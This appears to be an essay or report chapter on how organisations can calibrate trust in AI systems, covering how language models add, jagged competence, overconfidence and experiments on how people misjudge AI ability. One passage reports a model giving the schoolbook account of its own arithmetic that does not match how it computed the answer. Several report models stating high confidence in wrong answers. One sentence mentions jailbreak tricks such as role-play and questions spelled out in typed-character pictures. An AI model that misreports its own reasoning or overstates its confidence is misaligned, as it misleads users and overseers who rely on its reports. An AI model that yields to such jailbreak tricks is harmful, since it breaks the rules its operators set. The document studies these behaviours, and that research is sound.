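# Institutional trust in AI systems whose competence is realised in non-human ways

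## Competence reached by non-human means, and why it complicates trust

Institutional trust in an AI system is an organisation's settled practice of relying on that system, with rules about how to use it, how to check it and who answers for it. Organisations have long relied on people in this way. A hospital hiring a surgeon looks at the exams she has passed, listens to her explain her decisions and asks about her past operations. From these it infers how she will do with new patients. The inference is usually good because surgeons learn, reason and make mistakes in much the same ways.

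Some AI systems now do skilled work by methods that no skilled person uses. Such a system can pass an exam and then fail on a case that a trainee would get right, and its explanations may describe a method it did not follow. An organisation then has to work out which of the usual signs of competence, such as exam results and explanations, are still informative, and what to use in place of the others. Adding two-digit numbers is a useful simple example, because the way people do it is familiar and researchers have closely studied how language models do it.

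### How language models add

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It acquires any method it has for arithmetic during this training, since its developers do not write one into it. Interpretability researchers try to recover such methods by examining the values inside the network as it runs. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for three mid-sized models. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

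These models represent each number by its position on a line, which gives its rough size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 6, 36 and 96 all sit at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10, so that circle encodes the last digit. The circle that repeats every 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. In symbols, the model's representation of a number *a* is a fixed mixture of *a* and the pairs cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

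The model adds by turning the dials. For 36 + 59, the ten dial starts at 6, moves on by 9 and stops at 5. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers of processing, components mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the place where the answer must appear. Layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a printed number. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that the model uses this structure by running it on one sum and overwriting its internal state for the first number with the helix that their formula gives for a different number. The answer shifted accordingly. They could not isolate the step at which the two helices become one, and they suspect that Llama also uses another method.

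Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does the same kind of sum. It reports two parallel paths, one that estimates roughly how large the answer is and one that works out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. This fits fairly well with the line and the dials, although the two teams used different techniques on different models.

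The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the schoolbook method, in which one adds the ones, carries the 1 and adds the tens. Anthropic suggests a reason: the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic with no such guide. As an account of how to add, the explanation is correct. As evidence about how this system adds, it is close to worthless. (Some caution is due here, since by Anthropic's own account the technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.)

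The mistakes matter more to an employer than the geometry does. When GPT-J answers a sum with a wrong number, it is ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. A teacher would put the answers that are ten too low down to a forgotten carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation and found that those answers do not come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to ten or more. The fault seems to lie at the reading-off stage, where the components that make the right answer more likely do the same for the numbers ten away from it. A supervisor who rechecked only the sums with a carry would therefore have done little better than one who rechecked sums at random.

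Even that lesson may not generalise. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises later work by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit addition, in which the errors do cluster in cases close to the threshold for a carry.

### Competence, performance and two opposite mistakes

Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of its sums right, so it would be odd to say that it cannot add, but also odd to say that it adds as a bookkeeper does. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) offers two terms that help describe this case. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be good without competence, as when a student cheats, or bad despite it, as when a student who knows the material panics.

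One mistake is anthropomorphism, which credits a system with human qualities on too little evidence. Someone makes this mistake if they take the carry-the-one explanation at face value and conclude that the model will handle a long column of figures like a patient clerk. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite mistake, which has had less attention, mechanistic chauvinism. It treats a method as incompetent merely because people do not use it. They sum up the chauvinist's view in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

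Their own test of competence is whether the system has learned a robust strategy that generalises, whoever else does or does not use it. They contrast two imaginary adding machines. The first holds a giant table of memorised sums and fails as soon as it meets a sum outside the table. The second has a general algorithm, perhaps one that no person has ever used, and can apply it to sums it has never met. Only the second is competent at addition. (Real cases are less tidy. Schoolchildren memorise the sums of single digits and then apply a procedure on top.)

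Some evidence suggests that language models are closer to the second machine. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces how Llama3.1-8B reasons about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, Llama does ordinary base-ten addition, 8 + 6 = 14, then converts 14 into the second month, although a model could in principle work directly on a circle of twelve. A table of memorised sums would be hard to reuse for other subjects in this way. There may also be a good engineering reason for the strange method. When Kantamneni and Tegmark simulated addition using only GPT-J's number line, without the dials, the simulation got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80%.

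But the method must be robust as well as general. GPT-J's method is general, but it gets nearly one sum in five wrong, so it is hard to call robust. A finding about one model also doesn't establish that the same is true of another. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a comparison of how different language models represent numbers, found that models with similar-looking representations can differ fundamentally in what those representations do.

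Millière and Rathkopf argue that whether a system has a given competence is an empirical question. They are answering the objection that human thinking is the only fair yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of competence with language, and they grant that people are a sensible place to start looking. Their reply seems right as philosophy, but it doesn't address another reason an institution might prefer the human method. People have watched each other add for centuries and know where they tend to make mistakes. An unfamiliar algorithm may be general and robust enough to count as competent without anyone having that knowledge of it.

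### Jaggedness and strange error

Jaggedness is uneven ability across tasks that look similar, or equally hard, to a person. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He also cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Gans, an economist, sees this mainly as an information problem, because users know a system's average quality but need to know how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

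He illustrates this with a bridge whose supports represent what the system knows. Stiff spans of 2 metres alternate with sagging spans of 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person who walks across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If safety requires less than 6 metres, the bridge is safe by the engineer's average but unsafe by the walker's. Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Similarly, benchmark scores can rise while users keep meeting surprising failures. A walker who can see the supports may cross the short spans and refuse the long ones, and so get some use out of a bridge that a walker who cannot see them should avoid altogether.

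The average assumes that tasks are spread evenly across the system's strong and weak areas. An office whose work falls mostly in the strong areas would do better than average, and one that sends the system only difficult cases would do worse. Neither can tell which it is without knowing where the system is reliable, and that information is scarce. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes jagged competence as "easy to observe and hard to explain".

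Strange error is a narrower idea, for which Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, set two conditions. The first is subtlety, which means that people would not notice the input feature that triggers the error, or would think it irrelevant. The second is radicality, which means that the error would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Their main example, now historical, comes from ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs on which researchers trained image-recognition programs. Other researchers picked out a subset by hand, called ImageNet-A, because it makes such programs fail badly. People can identify these natural, unaltered photographs, but ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, gave them wildly wrong labels.

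On Rathkopf and Heinrichs's account, errors of this kind arise because people and machines order the possible answers differently. To a person, the nearest wrong answer to "elephant" is something like "hippopotamus", but a network may place "hippopotamus" next to "cube". Radical errors therefore need a large space of answers, and a system that only classifies a disease as present or absent has little room for them. By the same reasoning, GPT-J's wrong sums are not strange errors, because an answer ten too low looks ordinary and only its cause is foreign. Such errors may be harder for a reviewer to deal with, since the reviewer will notice a strange answer but may explain away a slip that looks familiar.

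### Trust, reliance and assurance

Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that "trust" is the right word when it comes to AI. On some philosophical accounts, to trust someone is to presume their goodwill, or to enter a relation in which trust invites trust in return, and neither makes sense for a program. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account does fit objects, because it treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that nobody who decides on the use of AI should be unquestioning about it. The general public may reasonably take that attitude towards the bodies that regulate and run the technology, but this differs from trusting the technology itself, much as one may trust a prison system without trusting a prisoner.

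"Trust" can therefore mean several things, which are worth distinguishing. Suppose an accounts office has a language model total its invoices.

Reliance is acting on a system's output. A clerk who pastes the model's total into the ledger relies on the model, even if he distrusts it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand, as when the clerk accepts short sums and reworks long ones because the office's records show that the model gets long ones wrong. Institutional trust lies in the office's rule, independent of this clerk, that the model may total invoices up to a certain amount, that a second person checks a sample, and that the head of accounts answers for the result. Assurance is gathering and checking evidence that justifies reliance to people who cannot inspect the system themselves, in this case the auditor, the tax authority and the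 customers.

An office may have a firm rule about when to trust a model, even though the rule has no basis in how reliable the model actually is. Or its clerks may have a good sense of when the model fails, but no written evidence that would satisfy an auditor.

### What existing safeguards assume about mistakes

Rathkopf and Heinrichs observe that people judging a human expert don't have to spell out what kinds of errors the expert makes, because they are prone to the same ones. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes some of these shared patterns. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Their mistakes cluster, so one wrong answer in calculus makes others likely, and they vary with fatigue and distraction. Mistakes also tend to come with doubt, since a person who is bad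 at calculus will often say "I don't know" when asked about it.

Institutions have built procedures around these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. A junior doctor's duty to call a senior one works only if the junior can tell when a case is too hard. An auditor who finds one bad entry checks the same person's other entries. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a survey of abilities that AI lacks, stresses that people also monitor their own progress and recover from errors midway, at least until they get bored or tired.

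Other safeguards in Schneier and Sanders's list depend much less on who made the mistake. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation, and the count reveals a missing clamp regardless of why it is missing. Double-entry bookkeeping works similarly. When the worker is a machine, the safeguards that need rethinking are those that monitor the worker.

Schneier and Sanders claimed in January 2025 that language models' errors, unlike people's, come at seemingly random times and do not cluster by topic, and that models give absurdly wrong answers as confidently as right ones. They added that some model failures do resemble human ones. Small changes of wording affect models' answers, as they do people's answers to opinion polls. Models also favour familiar names, much as people seize on whatever comes to mind first, and some lose track of the middle of long documents. Many of the tricks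 that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on a person, but others, such as spelling out a forbidden question in pictures made of typed characters, would not.

### Random and overconfident, two years on

Evidence suggests that AI systems' errors are not random. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used a small, older model to score 6,529 questions about 303 contracts by how likely other models were to get them wrong. The riskiest 23% of questions accounted for 66% of the estimated errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, the scores ranked a question it got wrong above one it got right about 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. Because the method needs the correct answers in advance, an organisation can use it to learn which kinds of question are risky but not to flag mistakes in live use. Arithmetic errors can have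 a pattern too. Bolton and colleagues found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such pattern.

Only one part of the claim holds up, which is that the clusters lie in unexpected places. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of French quiz questions, people did gradually worse as the questions on a topic went from beginner to expert level. On topics unfamiliar to the models, their accuracy stayed close to chance at every level, even beginner. Only five people took part in the comparison, but if the result holds, a few easy questions on each topic would reveal more about a model than one hard exam on a familiar topic.

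The charge of overconfidence has held up better. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that they gave 72% of their wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put its confidence at about 98 and was right about 82% of the time, while the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found overconfidence in a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Given legal questions whose listed answers were all wrong, it chose one anyway in 60% of cases, with an average confidence of 91%. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared two GPT-5.6 models with a person on Dutch word puzzles. The models' wrong answers were much like the person's, in that they fitted one or two of the clues. But the person left 47 answers blank because they couldn't find a good one, while the models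 left 17 and 7, mostly because they got stuck in loops until they ran out of space.

Still, a model is not always just as confident when it is wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts were far too high, but they had some value as a ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are few to draw conclusions from, and mathematicians also misjudge which problems will turn out to be solvable.

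On easier material, the best models look respectable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. One volunteer with a minute per question is a weak standard for human judgement, but the models differ enough to matter to a buyer. One of Google's more recent models scored worst, so a later release date does not guarantee better calibration.

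An organisation can therefore make some use of a model's stated confidence if it checks its own records for how often answers marked "90% sure" were correct on its own tasks. In the legal test, discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong ones, but finding that threshold required a set of questions with known answers.

Schneier and Sanders were right on the simplest point, fatigue. Rotating a model off shift achieves nothing. Because a model does not tire, a reviewer can ask it the same question many times in different words and compare the answers, a check that staff would not put up with. This catches errors that change with the wording, but not those the model makes every time, which are the kind the contract study was about. With such errors, asking five times may produce the same wrong answer five times, and a reviewer could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

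## How people misjudge what an AI system can do

Anyone choosing an AI system sees it do a few tasks and has to guess how well it will do the rest. With a new colleague, the difficulty of those tasks is a good guide. Someone who can draft a difficult contract can almost certainly total an invoice, and it is probably unwise to give contract drafting to someone who can't.

Human projection means assuming that tasks people find easy, hard or similar are also easy, hard or similar for an AI system. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) built a mathematical model of this habit and tested it in several experiments. Their results give decision-makers reason not to infer that a system is poor in general because it fails at something people find easy, or good in general because it succeeds at something people find hard.

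### Easy failures and hard successes

The model starts from how people judge one another. An observer can see how difficult a task is but not how much ability a person has. The person is more likely to succeed if they have more ability or the task is easier.

Suppose half the applicants for a bookkeeping job are strong and half are weak. Suppose also that strong applicants get an easy sum right 99% of the time and a hard tax question right 60% of the time, while weak applicants get them right 90% and 20% of the time. An applicant who gets the sum wrong is ten times as likely to be weak as strong, but one who gets the tax question wrong is only twice as likely to be weak. A correct answer to the tax question makes the applicant three times as likely to be strong as weak, while a correct answer to the sum barely changes the odds. So with people, it makes sense to infer a lot from failures on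 easy tasks and successes on hard ones.

In the model, projection affects how difficult the observer thinks a task is for an AI system. This perceived difficulty is λ times the difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times the difficulty for the system, where λ lies between 0 and 1. An observer with λ = 1 assumes that a task is as difficult for the system as it is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that the observer has only a vague impression of which tasks are hard for the system and fills the gaps with what they know about people.

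To test the idea, researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor guide to whether an AI would get them right. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty. That model is long obsolete, but the experiment was about the people judging it.

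In one experiment, 911 people were paid to predict, as accurately as they could, whether ChatGPT had answered various questions correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The first group expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, which overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as expectations of people did. This may just reflect a belief that computers are good at maths, rather than a weaker assumption that questions hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT, because the expectations of the most optimistic tenth of those judging people fell almost as gently.

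Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one other question and revised a prediction. The difficulty of that question affected their revisions, although it should have made no difference. A success raised the prediction by about 8 points more for every 50 percentage points of extra difficulty, and a failure lowered it by about 4 points more for every 50 points less difficulty. At least in this experiment, difficulty distorted inferences from hard successes more than inferences from easy failures.

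### Reasonable and unreasonable mistakes

People also assume that an AI system shares their sense of which things are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to an answer the site's staff have checked, so when it chooses the wrong one, the parent gets sound advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither helps, but a person might make the first mistake and probably wouldn't make the second.

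The researchers collected pairs of real exchanges in which both answers were equally useless, according to parents who rated them, but one was a more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. About half the parents saw the reasonable kind of mistake and half the unreasonable kind. After unreasonable mistakes, the parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. Offered a link either to the chatbot or to a list of articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, against 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks 3.3% and 1.3% actually used it. (That is roughly 15 people against 6, so the difference in link choices is the sturdier result.)

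An answer about baby food would suggest that a human adviser wasn't listening, but it means much less when it comes from Dewey, because the software measures similarity between texts differently than a person does. Users rate most of Dewey's answers as very useful.

Still, Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. A typical user knows very little about how a system works or what its developers trained it on, and human performance is a natural place to start. Someone who judged each kind of task only by results on that task would avoid the distortion but learn more slowly, and might go without a useful system in the meantime. An institution can wait for those results more easily than a parent with a phone can.

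### Why a firm may adopt everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux extended their model to a firm that has two types of task, one easy for people and one hard, and can give each type to its staff or to an AI system. The firm knows how good its staff are, but learns how good the AI is only by giving it work. An arrangement can last if the firm's belief about the AI is the best fit to the results it sees and its choice is the best one given that belief, which economists call a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that if the firm projects fully, using AI for only one of the two types can never last, even when that would be the most profitable choice.

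In one experiment, people got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of each. A firm with these success rates should use AI only for the hard problems. But if it does, it will see the AI get 66% right where its staff got 23%. A firm that ranks all workers on a single scale of ability will then conclude that the AI must be better at easy problems too, and hand those over as well.

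Poor results on easy problems may not make the firm reconsider using the AI, because it looks for the single level of ability that best explains all the results together. With the standard curve for grading school tests, the best fit is an AI that should get about 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones right. Both figures are far from the actual results, but an AI with that ability would be better than the staff at everything, so the firm keeps using it. A separate tally for easy problems would have shown that the AI got 66% right, compared with 78% for the staff.

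A firm that tried the AI on easy problems first would make the opposite mistake. It would see the AI do worse than its staff, conclude that the AI had low ability and stop using it altogether. It would then get no further results to correct its opinion. This is why, in the model, a firm can go on using no AI indefinitely, however good the AI is. When Dreyfuss and Raux let the technology improve over time, the projecting firm adopted it too late and then used it for too many tasks.

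Full projection is an extreme assumption, and an experiment tested a milder version. For each of 60 maths problems, half of them easy for people and half hard, participants chose whether to give it to a human or to an AI, and immediately saw whether their pick had succeeded. At the end they decided who should do ten more problems of each type. For 59 participants the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced its answers as if typing them. For the other 58 it was a "black box", and the instructions avoided any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both types of problem, compared with 15% in the black box group. The correct choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

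These figures come from the later and smaller of two samples. In the earlier one, with groups of 150 and 159 people, the black box also reduced over-adoption but didn't make the correct choice more common. Many participants had apparently not realised which problems were hard for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level in the instructions for the later sample. They also chose the success rates to make over-adoption likely, so the 34% figure does not estimate how often real firms choose wrongly. Most participants chose correctly even with Morgan, though under the theorem someone who projected fully could not have done so.

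### What people generalise from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference without assuming that difficulty drives it. They use "human generalisation function" to mean how likely a person thinks a model is to get one question right after seeing its answer to another. They collected 18,972 examples online, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw an answer to a different question, and estimated again.

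For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate of performance on the other. They saw a right answer about a television sitcom, for example, as irrelevant to arithmetic. When they did generalise, they did so in fairly regular ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to rank pairs that changed people's minds above pairs that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also predicted that wrong answers would change minds more often than right ones (46% of cases versus 32%).

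If people choose tasks for a system by guessing what it can do, a more capable system can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first model soon learn to use it only for arithmetic. Users of the second see it do advanced calculus, give it all their mathematics and get wrong answers to the single-variable questions. More of the answers they get are wrong, even though their model can do everything the first can.

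They looked for this effect in eight models of the time, scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's results. GPT-4 scored best of the eight if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, but worst if they required 99%.

The data do show that reversal, but it is very small. At the 99% threshold all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and at 90% GPT-4 still comes first. The 99% score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong. On those questions, BERT predicted that people who had seen one answer would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and the much weaker Alpaca about 61%. These figures are predictions because nobody surveyed people about each model. The firmer finding is that people were bad at telling where any of these models would fail, and that GPT-4's much greater ability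 did not help them. When a model gets more answers right, people become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) raises the worry that practitioners in organisations who see strong benchmark results may assume the gains extend to many tasks that nobody has tested.

### An experiment in which easy failures mattered little

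Not all the evidence points to strong projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with forks. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five diagrams wrong, and the errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

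Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them, so the bids measure reliance better than a questionnaire would. Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But they were similar whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted a larger difference.

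The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, difficulty had only a modest effect on how people interpreted a failure, and Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect gaps of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Their participants also saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, while the maths participants saw one result. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones, even though the bids barely moved. In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams cut bids clearly more than five on hard ones.

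Anthis and colleagues propose an explanation based on a system's jagged frontier, the boundary between what it can and can't do. They distinguish whether the frontier matches users' expectations from whether it is clear, meaning that users can see where it is. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people know exactly what to expect from it and use it without hesitation. In the diagram study, the errors followed a simple pattern in every group, so the frontier was perhaps equally clear to all participants.

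Strange errors, which people wouldn't see coming even after several examples, make the frontier unclear. The researchers expect an unclear frontier to put people off more than an unexpected one. They suggest testing this by tying errors to something people would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by scattering errors at random. Nobody has yet run that test, but if the researchers are right, an institution should worry less about whether a system fails in human ways and more about whether its staff can learn where it fails.

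### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers have long found that people use a tool less after watching it fail. MIT's *How we really judge AI* traces the debate to an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", which found that people were less forgiving of errors by an algorithm than of errors by a person. But a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred advice from an algorithm. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection may help explain these conflicting findings, since it can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what they have seen.

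Two large reviews have pooled experiments on whether people prefer AI or humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. For example, MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for detecting skin cancer because they feel their case is unique. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review of consumer research with 76,142 participants, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

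An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that its staff or customers will resist AI, and a general dislike of machines is probably no longer its main problem. Projection distorts perceived capability, which is one of the two conditions in the first review. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, likewise finds that people both underuse good systems and rely too much on poor ones.

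The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises another meta-analysis, reports that people rate AI advice as highly as human advice when they only have to evaluate it, but prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it. Staff may therefore respond more favourably to a proposed system in a survey than they do in their first month of using it.

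### Does feedback correct the bias?

People do not always learn from experience. In the 60-round study, 45% of participants working with Morgan ended up with the wrong arrangement, even though they saw the outcome of every choice.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied a simpler kind of learning. In each of 50 rounds, their 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, saw which colour a simulated AI judged more numerous and how confident it was, and then said whether the AI was right. They got feedback immediately. The two colours were equally numerous, so the confidence score was the only clue. Participants with an overconfident AI judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Those with an underconfident AI did about as well. Another group had an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. Their accuracy rose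 from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

People can learn to discount an overconfident system's claims, but many struggle when a system is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A system that fails on work people find easy and succeeds on work they find hard is similarly difficult to judge, because people naturally expect it to do better on the easy work.

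The conditions were also easier than those in most offices. The AI never changed, every judgement got immediate, accurate feedback, and the AI's confidence scores were far enough apart that a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time. A real model's scores may be much less informative. When nearly all of them are close to the maximum, as GPT-5.6 Sol's seem to be, a user can learn to lower them all but not which answers to doubt. Users also can't count on the model to correct its own overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a record of their own successes and failures, and all of them remained overconfident about which tasks they could solve, although some, notably Claude models, became much less so.

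People also carry their estimate of an AI system's accuracy from one task to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The assistant's accuracy differed from task to task. When people's estimate of its accuracy after one task was 10 percentage points higher, their estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, before seeing it do that task. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Users of an assistant that is excellent at grammar would thus trust its travel planning more than they have reason to, and would be slow to correct this.

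### What online samples cannot show

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take part in studies. In the 60-round study, each success earned three cents. Participants decided alone, within about 15 minutes, on tasks that weren't part of their jobs. In an institution, several people decide over months, with contracts to sign and auditors to satisfy. The institution's records may reduce the effect of one person's projection, but a single absurd mistake, retold in every meeting, may also count for more than the records. These experiments don't show which happens more often, because none of them studied a group making a rule.

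Expertise probably doesn't remove the problem. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study in which good AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, which includes a field study of investment decisions, found that experts trusted AI to use explicit knowledge but had less faith in its use of tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. They too started from a theory of what machines are good at, though it was not simply that tasks hard for people are hard for AI. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that even researchers who use language models to simulate people can slip into expecting the models to generalise as people do.

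Professionals also have motives that study participants recruited on Prolific lack. Irlenbusch notes that people sometimes hand decisions to AI to shift responsibility. Someone who does this may still judge accurately what the system can do.

### What an organisation can do

The easiest measure is to present the system neutrally, without a human name, a typing effect or a chatty first person. The American Marketing Association instead recommends humanlike qualities, such as empathetic language, because they foster trust. But an institution's aim is calibrated trust, and the Morgan experiment favours the black box on that measure. However, participants also thought less of the black box in general and gave it fewer problems. Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical decisions in which telling people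 about possible AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's biases.

Records are a stronger remedy, provided they separate each type of task and show the staff's success rate next to the system's. A firm with only one overall figure is in much the same position as the projecting firm in the model. The records also need to cover a fairly large number of problems. With only 30 easy problems, an AI whose true success rate is 66% will typically score about 9 points too high or too low, enough to hide much of its 12-point deficit against people. The AI and the staff each need to attempt roughly a hundred problems before a gap of that size can be distinguished from chance.

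Staff's stated plans for using AI cannot replace a record of their actual use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when the task came up. An organisation that relies on stated plans may not even know for which tasks it should record AI use.

An organisation should decide whether to use AI for one type of task at a time. Permission to summarise reports shouldn't extend to drafting them until the system has been tested on drafting, however good its summaries are. Equally, one embarrassing failure at summarising is a poor reason to cancel a drafting trial. An organisation that has ruled AI out can still occasionally run the system in the background on a sample of cases, since otherwise it won't find out when its opinion is out of date.

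It is hard to decide what counts as one type of task, because people group tasks by what looks similar to them. Vafa and colleagues describe an older model, Llama-2 70B, that correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identically worded question. Anyone keeping records would have put both questions under the same heading. If results under one heading vary for no visible reason, the organisation should split the heading or check every case, even if the average looks good.

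## Testing ability without relying on exams made for people

An organisation only has records of systems it already uses, so it has to test a new one before adopting it. The obvious choice is an exam that people take, and many standard tests for language models take their questions from school, university-entrance and medical exams.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam covers a tiny part of what a candidate will later have to do, but it works because people misunderstand any idea in only a few ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally.

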